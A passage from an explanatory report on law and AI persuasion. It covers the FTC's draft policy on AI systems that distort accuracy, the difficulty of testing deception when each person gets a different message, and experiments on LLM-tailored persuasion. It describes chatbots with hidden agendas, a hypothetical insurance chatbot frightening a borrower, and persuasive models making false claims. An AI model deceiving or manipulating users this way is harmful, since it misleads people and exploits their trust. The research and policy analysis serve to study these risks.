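Seven weeks before the pricing proposal, the FTC had applied similar reasoning to AI systems' answers. President Trump had ordered the agency to address state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The FTC (2026) announced a draft after a 2–0 vote, and the Federal Register published it on 7 July as the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The FTC said the comments, which closed on 31 July, would help it write a final policy, but it does not appear to have issued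 one.

The law firm Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* summarizes the argument. AI companies market their systems as tools for solving problems, and so represent, explicitly or implicitly, that the systems give the best answers reasonably achievable. People have learned to trust them, and one developer found that users accept answers without further checking more than 90% of the time. Users therefore reasonably expect a system to pursue the objective they give it, and to be accurate unless they are told otherwise. A company that deliberately steers answers towards another objective without clearly disclosing it is probably deceiving its users, whatever its motive. Mistakes and "hallucinations", which are unintended false statements by AI systems, are not deceptive in themselves.

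In a passage that Zweifel-Keegan quotes in *A view from DC*, the FTC accepts that users might expect a chatbot to balance accuracy with "succinctness, clarity, relevance" and other aims, or might ask for something inaccurate because it is entertaining. But in the FTC's view, users do not expect a "hidden agenda".

The FTC's examples of hidden agendas are political. They include correcting for what a developer regards as historical injustices, and altering answers to comply with a Colorado law on discriminatory outcomes, which the state has since replaced. In its statement *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center rejects the premise that reducing bias makes a system less accurate and urges the FTC to abandon the proposal.

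In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026), a more sympathetic critic, supports applying deception law to AI but objects that the FTC does so selectively. For example, the draft exempts limits that companies impose for cybersecurity, though these can also stop users from getting what they asked for. Sayyed warns that penalising only one political direction would invite a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment, and argues that the FTC should act against any undisclosed objective that materially departs from an expectation the FTC can prove.

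Such a neutral rule could also cover selling. If a chatbot presented itself as an independent financial adviser while steering people towards insurance that paid it a commission, it would have a hidden agenda in the ordinary sense. A shop's own assistant would be a harder case, since customers presumably expect it to try to sell them things.

### Relying on a shared expectation

The pricing proposal protects people's general expectation that prices aren't tailored to them. The AI proposal protects a related expectation, that a system is working on the user's request and not on someone else's undisclosed purpose. Neither proposal requires an individual standard, because the FTC can establish what people in general expect, show that a company departed from it, and check whether the company told them. Customers may have received different prices or answers, but the company didn't tell any of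 them how those were produced.

When the claim is that a seller failed to disclose personalised pricing, the usual kinds of evidence become useful again. A party can survey several hundred shoppers on whether they assume that a listed price is the same for everyone, even if each of them would be shown a different price. The missing disclosure might also give private plaintiffs a question common to the whole class. They would still have difficulty proving losses, because the class could include people who paid less than they would have without personalisation.

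Critics of both proposals doubt that the FTC has shown that consumers hold these expectations. Gilman asks how many consumers must expect a uniform price, how consistently, and whether they must be a majority. The 1983 statement suggests that a significant minority could be enough, but the FTC would still have to show that such a minority expects uniform prices. In its pricing proposal, the FTC cites a survey in which 67% of Americans reported understanding little or nothing about what companies do with their data, and research in which consumers judged individually set prices less fair. Neither finding shows that shoppers expect everyone to pay the same price.

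Sayyed similarly argues that the 90% figure shows that people rely on chatbots' answers, but not what they believe about the objectives behind them. Slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" are too vague to count as promises about how a company trains its system. Sayyed wants surveys or other evidence for each company's claims. These are good objections to the FTC's current evidence but not to its method, since an agency could commission the missing surveys.

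Disclosure raises more practical problems. Gilman notes that an average supermarket stocks more than 31,000 items, and asks whether a sign at the entrance would have to describe the data and algorithms behind every price. Shoppers might not read the sign, and those who did might change their behaviour in ways that reduced the benefits of personalised pricing.

Even with better evidence, an expectation would protect people only while they held it, and companies can change what people expect by disclosing their practices. If most shops disclosed that their prices were personalised, shoppers would stop expecting uniform ones, and the FTC would lose its argument that an undisclosed personalised price deceives them. Disclosure may also do little to reduce the influence itself. A borrower who knows that the chatbot adapts its messages to personal data may be just as frightened when it mentions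 the hospital stay.

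## Why the legal tests fail when each message has one recipient

The FTC's two proposals avoid the problem of tailoring by relying on an expectation that all customers share. They do little for a borrower whom a chatbot misleads with a message written only for them. The ordinary tests still apply to that case, and simple arithmetic shows how they can go wrong.

### Fifty messages for a thousand people

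In this invented example, a trader wants to sell an insurance policy to 1,000 consumers and has 50 messages to choose from. Each message would mislead a different 20 consumers into buying, so exactly one of the 50 messages would mislead each consumer.

A regulator tests one of the messages on all 1,000 people, and it misleads 20 of them, or 2%. An EU judge would probably conclude that the message does not mislead the average consumer, and 2% is far below the shares that American courts have treated as enough to show deception. The regulator then tests the other 49 messages and finds that each one also misleads 2%.

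The number of people the trader really misleads depends on who receives which message, and the regulator's tests leave that out.

| How the trader sends the messages | Result when the regulator tests any one message on everyone | People the trader misleads |
|---|---|---|
| The same message to everyone | 2% | 20 |
| A random message to each person | 2% | about 20 |
| 30% of people get the message that misleads them | 2% | 300 |
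| Everyone gets the message that misleads them | 2% | 1,000 |

The trader does not need to be especially accurate in predicting which message will mislead each person. A system that is right about 300 people and wrong about 700 still misleads fifteen times as many people as a single message sent to everyone. Finer tailoring also makes each message look less misleading when tested. If the trader had 100 messages that each misled a different ten people, each message would mislead only 1% of the people it was tested on, but a system that was right about 30% of people would still mislead 300.

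The example assumes that different messages mislead different people, and that the trader can match messages to people much better than chance. If the same message misled everybody, the trader would have no reason to tailor, and the message would fail the ordinary test. Real cases probably fall between these extremes. Suppose each message misled 100 people, so that everyone was susceptible to five of the 50. Any one message would then score 10% on the test, which might be enough for an American court. Only experiments can show whether the second assumption holds. The 30% figure is illustrative.

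Traders could exploit a minority's weaknesses long before they could tailor offers to individuals. *Manipulation by algorithms* (Hacker, 2023) gives the example of a contract with a low introductory rate followed by steep increases. The trader offers it to everyone, and mostly the very short-sighted accept. With targeting, the trader makes the offer only to people it expects to be receptive. This can also weaken enforcement, because people who see through a public offer can warn others or complain to a regulator. When messages are targeted, the 980 people in the example who would have understood a message correctly might never see it.

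### Profiles built from data and consumers imagined by judges

Mocanu and Sibony trace the problem to a mismatch in how traders and judges picture the consumer. Traders draw on large amounts of data about each person, while judges construct the average consumer from their own assumptions. The target-group and vulnerable-group tests have largely the same problem, since judges may rely on their own ideas of how young, old or bereaved people behave. Mocanu and Sibony call the difference in detail between the two pictures an "immense granularity gap" and find it hard to see how the existing standards could protect people despite it.

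They also expect the gap to last, because traders and courts have different incentives. A trader who adds data to a profile can hope to sell more or charge more for advertising space, while a court earns nothing by making its assumptions about consumers more accurate.

The law's picture of consumers can differ from the market's without being defective, and Mocanu and Sibony do not claim that the law must copy the market's. A speed limit works well enough even though it ignores how well each driver drives, and drivers' skills do not change in response to it. The average-consumer standard is similarly rough, but a trader with detailed profiles may be able to find exactly the people it leaves out and write to them.

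### Testing each message on the people who received it

EU law's target-group test already seems to handle messages sent to one person. Strycharz and Duivenvoorde (2021) report in *The exploitation of vulnerability through personalised marketing communication* that the Court of Justice has confirmed that even a communication with a single consumer is a commercial practice under the UCPD. The law therefore covers tailored messages, and the judge only has to decide which consumer to imagine receiving them.

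Suppose message 17 of the 50 goes only to the 20 people it misleads. If the judge treats those 20 as the target group, the message misleads the group's average member and the trader has broken the law. The regulator can make the same argument about each of the other 49 messages. The test therefore works if the regulator knows who received each message.

The UCPD's group test works less well if the trader's system makes mistakes. Suppose the system is right 30% of the time and sends each message to 20 people. Message 17 then misleads six of its recipients, while the other 14 understand it. The UCPD's test is not statistical, so a judge could still find a breach, but "the average member of the group" sounds more like one of the 14. The American test would be easier to satisfy, because six out of 20 is a significant minority. Although a trader with a mediocre system would still mislead 300 people,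 it might be safer in the EU than a trader with an accurate one.

Choosing the right benchmark does not settle whether the trader did anything wrong, either. Strycharz and Duivenvoorde consider a taxi company that knows a customer's phone is about to die. They think charging this customer more would probably not count as an aggressive practice, because a high price alone puts no pressure on anyone. A pop-up telling the customer that their battery is low and they should book immediately might count as one. Advertising a book about sleep to people awake at three in the morning is probably lawful, but doing it repeatedly through the night might not be. Duivenvoorde (2023) argues in *Consumer Protection in the Age of Personalised Marketing* that the UCPD mainly ensures that consumers get correct information and otherwise prohibits only blatant pressure, whereas personalised marketing often works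 more subtly.

Strycharz and Duivenvoorde accept that the target-group test could help when a trader aims an advertisement at a recognisable segment, such as people with a personality trait that makes them less rational about the offer. They are much more doubtful about messages tailored to individuals, because it is unclear how to define the group, what happens when it has only one member, how to prove what the trader did, and whether anyone knew which weakness the trader was exploiting.

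### Groups defined by their weakness

In the invented example, the 20 people whom message 17 misleads may have nothing else in common. If the regulator defines the group as "people whom message 17 misleads", the message misleads the average member by definition, so the judge has nothing left to decide. By the same reasoning, any message that misled anybody would fail the test. The few Americans who think that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark would form their own group, and the bakery would be liable to them.

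A judge can tell who is a child or a doctor without knowing how they reacted to the advertisement, and can then consider their reaction separately. Tailoring often doesn't rely on such categories. Duivenvoorde points out that companies may target people by a combination of characteristics, such as several demographic facts and past searches, whereas the group tests essentially require a specific group with uniform characteristics that set it apart from the average consumer.

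The regulator could instead define the group as everyone the trader's system chose to send message 17 to. This avoids the circularity, because the system may have chosen wrongly, as it did with the 14 people who understood the message. But if the system chose recipients by their predicted response, its choice shows only that the trader expected them to buy. A shop also advertises running shoes to the people it expects to buy them, and those people usually buy because they like running. The judge would still need a reason to think that message 17 sells policies by misleading its recipients rather than by telling them something useful.

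The judge would also have to decide how much care to expect from the group. For children, a judge can lower the standard to the attention usual at their age. The right standard is much less clear for adults whom a trader selected because they are impulsive. If the judge expects no more self-control than they have, the trader may have to protect them from every hasty purchase. If the judge expects ordinary self-control, the group test gives them no more protection than the average-consumer test.

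Strycharz and Duivenvoorde suggest using the UCPD's general prohibition here. A trader who targets impulsive people with products they are likely to regret buying might breach the requirement of professional diligence, even without misleading or pressuring them. This avoids some of the difficulty because the judge can consider what the trader was selling and to whom, rather than how much self-control the customers should have had. But the regulator would still have to show that the trader targeted impulsive people. Strycharz and Duivenvoorde also warn that courts have rarely used the prohibition and that professional diligence is a notoriously vague idea.

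### Groups of one

If a trader tailors marketing finely enough, each target group has a single member. Strycharz and Duivenvoorde report that the Dutch consumer authority's 2020 guidance allows an individual consumer to be the "target group" in that case. They question whether this fits the UCPD, which refers to a group.

The European Commission took a similar view in its December 2021 guidance, which does not bind courts. It suggested that the benchmark for a highly personalised practice could be formulated "from the perspective of a single person" who was subject to it. Mocanu and Sibony say this looks like a U-turn, since the UCPD directs judges to consider a consumer's typical reaction.

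When a message has only one recipient, the average consumer is that recipient, so a judge who applied the test literally would have to work out how this customer, with this history and in this mood, reacted to it. Courts adopted the average consumer partly to avoid such inquiries. Like an experimenter, the judge also could not observe what the same customer would have done without the message. The customer may sincerely say they would never have bought the policy, but they may be wrong, and regret could easily colour their memory.

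Mocanu and Sibony note that the Commission, in its guidance, wrote of "a single person" rather than of the consumer whom the trader targeted. They think courts might therefore imagine a generic individual facing such a practice instead of examining the real customer. The judge would then have to decide which of the real customer's traits to give this imagined person, who would be the average consumer if given none of them and the real customer if given all of them. A judge might reasonably include the customer's recent hospital stay and leave out an unusual fear of illness, but the Commission does not explain how to choose.

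The usual objection to an individual standard is that traders cannot know in advance how each reader will react. This is less convincing when the trader chose the message because of a prediction about that reader. Mocanu and Sibony raise a different objection, which still applies, that "standards would not be standards if they became granular". EU law uses a common standard so that courts in different countries will judge practices alike, and a separate standard for each person would defeat that purpose.

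### Messages that nobody can collect

An authority has to know what a trader told people to judge whether the marketing is unlawful. Duivenvoorde notes that this was typically easy with mass media, where one advertisement usually went to the general public. With personalised marketing, each consumer may see something different, and software may keep changing it. In his view, the UCPD gives authorities no tools to deal with this. Mocanu and Sibony cite a 2022 study for the Commission in which most of the experts consulted considered data-driven personalisation more problematic than ordinary manipulative design, especially because it is harder to identify and investigate.

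Customers' own complaints and lawsuits are unlikely to fill the gap. The people whom message 17 misled do not know each other, and they usually do not know that anyone else saw a different message. If one of them complains, the complaint may look like an isolated misunderstanding. Even if several found each other, an American lawyer would find fifty small class actions much less attractive than one large one.

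In *Deception by Design*, the law professor Lauren Willis examines how sending each person a different message affects the usual ways of proving deception in American courts. She explains that expert readings, consumer tests and randomised experiments all focus on specific, identified marketing materials. The test subjects must also resemble the real recipients in the ways that matter, and researchers may be unable to find such people. Researchers also cannot recreate the moment at which a message arrived, such as when a worried borrower read a sales pitch at midnight.

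In the invented example, researchers would have to screen about 10,000 people to find 200 like those whom message 17 misleads, and they would need to know what to screen for. They could instead show the message to 200 unscreened people and a neutral version to another 200. But suppose 10% of the second group report the misleading claim by guessing. Chance alone would then commonly produce a difference of about three percentage points between the groups, which is larger than the two-point effect the researchers are trying to detect. They would also have to repeat the experiment for the other 49 messages.

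A real campaign could involve thousands of versions, and Willis argued in 2020 that analysing even a representative sample would be impracticable. That seems less of a problem now that language models can sort large numbers of sales conversations by what the trader told each customer. But a regulator would still have to obtain the conversations and would lack suitable test subjects.

The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, requires some records. The largest platforms must publish a database of the advertisements they display, stating whether the advertiser meant to target particular groups and, if so, the main parameters used. Duivenvoorde expects this to help authorities work out whom an advertisement targeted and therefore which benchmark to use, but he doubts that the listed parameters will always reveal that an advertiser was targeting a vulnerability. The database also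 does not cover what companies do in their own apps and online shops, so it would contain nothing about the loan chatbot's conversations.

### Weaknesses that nobody identified

The trader might not know what it is doing if it relies on automated A/B testing, in which software sends different versions of a message to different customers and records who buys. The software then looks for patterns linking customers' recorded traits to the versions that worked, uses them to choose a version for the next customer, and updates them as more results come in. If it measures success only by sales, a sale to someone who misunderstood the message counts as much as a sale to someone who understood it. In the invented example, such software could gradually sort customers into the 50 groups without any employee describing the groups or knowing that they exist.

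Strycharz and Duivenvoorde note that companies can find the most persuasive technique for each consumer in this way without knowing what individual changes to the algorithm do. Hacker likewise warns that such models may exploit consumers' weaknesses whether or not the people using them intend it. Willis goes further and argues that when deceiving consumers is profitable, algorithms designed only to maximise profit will inevitably deceive them. That condition matters because if misled customers often cancel and get their money back, and the trader's software counts those cancellations as losses, the software is much less likely to favour misleading messages. But many people who buy insurance they do not need never find out.

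American law does not generally require proof that a business meant to deceive anyone. But Willis points out that lawyers often rely on internal records or testimony showing intent to deceive, because it is powerful evidence. If no one at the company had that intent, this evidence will not exist. The FTC could also lose two of the presumptions in its 1983 statement, which apply to meanings the seller intended.

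In the EU, two tests depend partly on what the trader knew or could have known. The vulnerable-group test includes a foreseeability condition, and in undue influence cases judges look for a misfortune "of which the trader is aware".

Profiles might make foreseeability easier to prove. Mocanu and Sibony argue that they allow traders to foresee which practices a consumer is likely to fall for. Strycharz and Duivenvoorde agree that the requirement may be easier to meet if a group's vulnerability is apparent from the trader's data, but still expect authorities to find it difficult in practice. Much depends on what the trader has to foresee. Suppose the software finds that one message sells unusually well to people who log in late at night, for a few minutes at a time, in the last week of the month. These people may be short of money, or exhausted, or share some other trait that has no name. The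 trader can foresee that they will buy without knowing why.

A court could decide that foreseeing the sale is enough, but the trader could just as easily foresee that an honest message would succeed. If the court instead required the trader to have foreseen that the message would impair these customers' judgement, a trader that never looked into why the message worked might escape liability. Even if the regulator proved foreseeability, it would still have to persuade the court that people who log in briefly, late at night, near the end of the month are a "clearly identifiable group".

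### Whether the standard or its enforcement is at fault

Industry groups reject much of this criticism. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE argues in *Digital fairness* (2025) that Europe already has enough rules and that the real problem is "uneven enforcement". It warns that redefining the average consumer would create vague standards and upset settled law. According to Goutbeek's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth to tackle Big Tech* (2025), Apple, Google, TikTok and others made similar arguments in the Commission's consultation on the Digital Fairness Act. These companies have an obvious interest in avoiding new rules.

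Others also think existing law can do a good deal. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, wrote in 2022 that the UCPD "appears sufficiently broad and flexible" to cover many common unfair digital practices, as Mocanu and Sibony report. The Commission blames weaknesses in consumer protection partly on insufficient enforcement, according to the European Parliament's *Digital Fairness Act* page, which tracks the legislation. The Commission's 2024 review of consumer law found the UCPD still fit for purpose in principle but becoming less effective against personalisation and several other practices, the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog reports.

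One argument for the existing law is that many tailored messages break rules that do not depend on a finely adjusted benchmark. DIGITALEUROPE points out that the UCPD already bans invented time limits. That ban applies even if a trader shows a false deadline only to people who respond to deadlines. Rules against false claims likewise cover a chatbot that wrongly tells one nervous borrower that the lender requires insurance. Such rules cover a lot of bad conduct, but not a message in which every sentence is true.

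DIGITALEUROPE also relies on the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which bans AI systems that exploit certain vulnerabilities. The ban covers only vulnerabilities related to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, according to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*. The Act also bans purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques, but both bans apply only if the practice causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Selling someone an unnecessary insurance policy might not be harmful enough.

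The average consumer is also more flexible than the critics sometimes suggest. After *Compass Banca*, a judge can take account of cognitive biases and of the situation in which the consumer decides. Anyone can come out of hospital frightened or have a phone that is about to die, so a judge can consider how a reasonably careful person would behave in those circumstances. This answers part of the complaint by Strycharz and Duivenvoorde that the standard ignores the vulnerability everyone experiences at times. This approach works less well for lasting traits such as exceptional credulity, because a reasonably careful person who is exceptionally credulous is close to a contradiction. Hinrichs and De Hert note that under *Compass Banca* a practice is still not unfair if it distorts only the behaviour of people less circumspect than average.

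A regulator might also avoid the problem in the invented example by treating the trader's whole system as the commercial practice, instead of testing the 50 messages one by one. The UCPD defines a practice broadly enough to make this arguable. The regulator would then count all the customers the system misled, which would be 300 or 1,000 rather than 20. With perfect targeting, the system would mislead the average consumer under any definition of "average". At 30%, an EU judge would again have to decide whether misleading a large minority was enough. The regulator would also still have to prove which customers the trader had misled.

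Enforcement has been weak, even where the law was clear enough to use. Mocanu and Sibony describe a case under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, about how Meta obtained permission to personalise advertising on Facebook and Instagram. The complaints date from 2018, and the Irish regulator ruled against Meta more than four years later. Mocanu and Sibony calculate that the fine of 390 million euros was about 0.3% of the company's annual turnover.

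To see what better enforcement could achieve, suppose a regulator had every message, the profile behind it, a record of what each customer then did, and enough staff to study it all. The difficulty of collecting messages would disappear, so it is a practical one. Private claimants would also benefit if they could use the records, though a court might still refuse to treat their claims as common. The regulator could find suitable test subjects more easily by looking for people with similar profiles, but would still struggle to recreate the moment at which a message arrived.

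Unidentified weaknesses are also partly a practical problem. With full records, the regulator could discover that a trader's software was sending frightening messages mainly to people who had recently been ill, even if the trader had never noticed. Even then, it would remain unclear whether the law should hold the trader responsible for such an unnoticed pattern, or protect people who share a weakness that has no name.

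The other two difficulties are mainly conceptual. With records of whom the trader selected, the regulator would no longer have to define a group by its weakness, but the records would not establish how much care the law should require of people selected for carelessness. When the group has only one member, a judge with a complete file on that customer would still have to decide whether to consider the real person or an imagined one with some of the same traits.

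The industry's argument is therefore strongest for false statements and for messages aimed at recognisable segments, where authorities mostly need better information and more resources. It is weakest for a chatbot that says only true things and adapts them to one customer, because even a well-funded regulator that read the whole conversation might not know whose reaction should count.

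## What experiments find when AI tailors persuasion

The trader with 50 messages is a threat only if software can match messages to people. Researchers test this by having an AI system tailor its messages to randomly chosen participants and giving the others something untailored. If the matching works, the first group should be persuaded more on average.

The measured effect of tailoring depends heavily on what the other participants receive. An extravert may prefer an advertisement written for extraverts to one written for introverts, but a plain advertisement might have worked better than both. A trader deciding whether to pay for personal data would want to compare the tailored message with the best one the same AI system could write without the data, but many experiments compare it with something easier to beat.

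### The first experiments

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reported that people responded better to messages that OpenAI's language models had written for their psychological type. The paper covers seven small studies with a total of 1,788 participants. In the first, 120 people compared pairs of iPhone advertisements. In one pair, for example, the model had written one advertisement for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and the other for someone "reserved and quiet". Participants rated on a scale which was more effective, then filled in a personality questionnaire. More extraverted people tended to prefer the advertisement written for extraverts, and the researchers found similar patterns for openness and conscientiousness but not for agreeableness. Results were less consistent in later studies of sports shoes,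 exercise and climate policy.

Some of the studies also asked how much participants would pay. In one, participants one standard deviation more extraverted than average said they would pay about $33 more for an iPhone after reading the advertisement tailored to extraverts. But each participant had read several advertisements and could compare them. For a later study, the researchers registered their analysis in advance and showed each of 320 people only one phone advertisement and one political speech. Participants still rated matching messages as more effective, but the effect on what they would pay was much smaller and not statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced it.

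Six of the seven studies compared a matching message with a mismatched one. Only the last, with 297 participants, compared advertisements written for each person with advertisements from a generic prompt. The general conclusion that personalised messages have more influence therefore mostly means that they have more influence than messages meant for somebody else. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, which used real political advertisements from Facebook, participants rated advertisements as more persuasive when they matched how open the participants were to new experiences, but these ratings don't show whether the advertisements changed anyone's mind.

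A few months later, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, compared arguments written with and without a reader's personal details. They asked 8,587 Americans for up to ten facts about themselves, including age, occupation, religion and party. OpenAI's GPT-4 then wrote each person an argument of about 200 words on one of four political issues. The researchers randomly chose whether to give GPT-4 some of the person's real details, false details or none. A control group read no argument.

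The arguments written without personal data raised support the most, by 6.20 percentage points over the control group. Correctly tailored arguments raised it by 4.83 points and wrongly tailored ones by 3.12. Across all the issues, the gap between tailored and untailored arguments could be due to chance, but on two of them, sanctions on China and support for NATO, the tailored arguments were significantly weaker. Arguments based on nine personal details worked about as well as those based on one.

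Tailoring would have come out ahead by 1.7 points if Hackenburg and Margetts had compared it only with the wrongly tailored arguments. They suggested that the influence of such models may come from their generic messages. Teeny and Matz, two of the researchers behind the earlier studies, warned against reading the result as proof that AI cannot make tailoring work. Hackenburg and Margetts agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024). They expected later experiments to find some advantage and thought their own result might be a lower bound. The reported p-value implies a margin of error of just over two points either way, so the experiment is compatible with a gain from tailoring of nearly one point.

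### GPT-4 as a debating opponent

Tailoring looked more powerful in conversation. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people hold short written debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side against either another participant or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

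The best-known result is that debating GPT-4 with personal data, rather than a human without it, raised the odds of greater agreement with the opponent by 81.2%. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so this increase would turn a 50% chance into about 64%. The figure combines the effect of the data with the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4, but it is easily mistaken for the effect of tailoring alone. For example, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, describe it as the increase due to personalisation when explaining how they chose their sample size.

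GPT-4 without the data raised the odds by 21.9% over human debaters, which was not significant. Dividing one estimate by the other suggests that the data increased GPT-4's odds by about 49%. That would be a large gain, but it rests on 150 debates in each condition and a p-value of 0.04, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. The true gain could plausibly range from almost nothing to more than a doubling. Human debaters showed no detectable gain from the same data.

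The format also differs from a sales conversation because participants had to argue for an assigned side, whereas customers are not told to argue against buying insurance. Arguing for that side left participants more convinced of it after most kinds of debate. GPT-4 with personal data was the only kind of opponent that avoided this effect, so part of its advantage may come from provoking less resistance. Salvi and colleagues also limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage, which left little room for argument in the untailored version.

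### The largest test

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured the gain from tailoring much more precisely. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The typical conversation lasted about nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement with political statements in percentage points, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

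The researchers tried three ways of personalising. The simplest was to put the participant's initial opinion, and their written reasons for it, into the model's instructions. The second was to train models further on earlier conversations accompanied by the same information and nine other facts about each participant, such as age and party. The third was to train a separate model to use all these data to choose the reply most likely to persuade the participant.

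On average, personalising added 0.43 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 0.22 to 0.64, so the gain is probably real. It was about a twentieth of the 8.34 points that models achieved when told only to be as persuasive as they could. No method of personalising added more than one point in any experiment.

Other changes increased persuasion more than personalising did. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence made it 2.29 points more persuasive than that simple instruction did. Choosing replies with a model trained to predict persuasion added 2.32 points for open-source models, but less for the leading commercial ones. The researchers estimated that each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. If so, personalising had about the same effect as one or two extra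 claims. However, many of these claims were false, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

Some of the other instructions involved a kind of psychological tailoring. One was to argue from moral values, and another was to use "deep canvassing", in which canvassers ask people about their experiences and listen without judging them. Both did worse than the simple instruction. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a later comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders, found a similar pattern. In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or open questions than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones. However, the persuaders chose their own approach and may have turned to stories when facts were not working.

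### Advertisements, donations and a flood barrier

Most of this evidence concerns politics, where people may already have firm opinions. Newer experiments cover products, charities and an invented public project, and their results are mixed.

For *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to write one-line phone advertisements aimed at people high in openness or neuroticism. They showed these to 400 participants alongside human-written ones. Participants high in openness rated the AI's openness advertisement 4.14 out of 5, while everyone else rated it 3.71. The neuroticism advertisement had no such effect, and the people it was aimed at seemed slightly less willing to buy. The openness result compares two kinds of people reading the same advertisement, so it may partly reflect that open people like advertisements more in general.

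In the second study, 800 people chose between a human-made advertisement and one made with newer AI models. Both advertisements used a general principle of persuasion, such as expert endorsement or popularity, and neither used personal data. People chose the AI version 59.1% of the time. This result does not directly measure the effect of tailoring, but it shows that a tailored advertisement now has to improve on a strong generic one.

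In the experiments in Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg's *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), American participants read six short social media posts, each asking for donations to a different cancer charity, and could divide a real ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the rest. Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the reader's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to someone with a very different profile.

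In the first experiment, with 658 participants, tailored posts raised no more than generic ones. In the second, with 642, tailored posts raised an average of 13.7% of the bonus and generic posts raised 11.1%. The difference was statistically significant but worth only about a quarter of a cent. It is also weaker evidence about AI because it averages over posts by people and by GPT-4.5. For the second experiment, the researchers recruited new human writers, who wrote for people like themselves, but reused the AI posts from the first. The effect of tailoring did not differ significantly between human and AI authors, but readers rated GPT-4.5's tailored and generic posts as about equally persuasive, at 4.93 and 4.94 out of 7.

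Wrong tailoring had a more consistent effect on the AI's posts. In both experiments, readers rated GPT-4.5's wrongly tailored posts as less persuasive than its generic ones. The effect on donations was less clear, since wrongly tailored posts raised less than correctly tailored ones in the first experiment and about as much as generic ones in the second.

A trader who works from guesses about customers would risk this penalty with every wrong guess. Suppose a correctly tailored message gains one point over a generic one and a wrongly tailored message loses two. Tailoring then beats the generic message only if more than two-thirds of the guesses are right. The trader with 50 messages could guess wrong often and still benefit from tailoring, because no single message worked on more than a few people. Wrong guesses do more harm when the generic message already works on many people.

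Tailoring can also fail when the system has the right facts. In *Personalized to Persuade* by Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), 407 people decided whether a fictional city should approve a budget that experts had recommended for the risks of a new flood barrier. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then argued against the experts. It used the same arguments with everyone, but for some participants it explained them with analogies from their work, studies or hobbies, and told them it was doing so. For some, it used a warm tone, with praise and emojis. The plain, neutral version was the most persuasive. Adding only the analogies or only the warm tone made the assistant less persuasive, and adding both made it no more persuasive than the plain version. Most participants who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation, whichever version they saw.

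This test is narrow because the assistant tailored its explanations but not its arguments. Participants could also see the tailoring, whereas Hackenburg and Margetts had told GPT-4 to conceal it. Still, many commercial chatbots similarly use stored facts about a user to illustrate answers.

Dalmiere and colleagues showed 835 people texts on ten divisive issues and personalised every text written by a model. GPT-4's personalised texts changed opinions no more than a neutral text did. The experiment had no untailored versions of the model-written texts for comparison, so it cannot show whether personalising helped or hurt.

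### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement disappears when we account for each study's precision. Hackenburg and Margetts's results are compatible with an average gain of about half a point. The debate experiment is also compatible with a small gain, because small studies that find a significant effect tend to overestimate it.

Teeny and Matz blame the quality of the profile. As Yazan and colleagues summarise their argument, people will not respond to a message based on their age or party if they do not think of themselves in those terms, so a persuader should use personality or moral values instead. Hackenburg and Margetts accept that GPT-4 may have misrepresented what particular groups believe, or may have reduced each group to its most common opinion. A message based on a stereotype of Democrats could put some Democrats off.

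This explanation probably accounts for some failures, but it does not fit all the results. Salvi and colleagues gave GPT-4 ordinary demographic facts and found a gain. Matz and colleagues used personality scores from a 30-item questionnaire, which is better information than most traders have, and still found no effect for some traits. When they gave ChatGPT a fuller personality profile, it tended to add the traits together without integrating them, so they used only each person's most distinctive trait. Newer models may handle a rich profile better. In the largest experiment, though, even a model trained to use personal data added less than a point.

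The strength of the untailored message seems at least as important. Yazan and colleagues describe how Lin and colleagues ran three experiments on political persuasion in which every chatbot had participants' political preferences. In a later analysis of the results, personalisation appeared to be the most effective strategy. Lin and colleagues then ran a fourth experiment in which some participants talked to a chatbot that did not personalise, and found no significant difference in persuasion. The chatbots in the first three experiments may have personalised more with people who were easier to persuade anyway.

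*Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025) found that a model was more persuasive than fixed human-written arguments when it debated interactively and combined personalised arguments with invented statistics. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of personalisation, because the interaction and the invented statistics could also have contributed. Only 33 people took part.

Few studies before 2026 compared AI with human persuaders. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) found seven that met their criteria, with 17,422 participants in total. On average, AI and humans were about equally persuasive. Only one of the seven, the GPT-4 debate study, tested personalised persuasion.

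### Profile data and live adaptation

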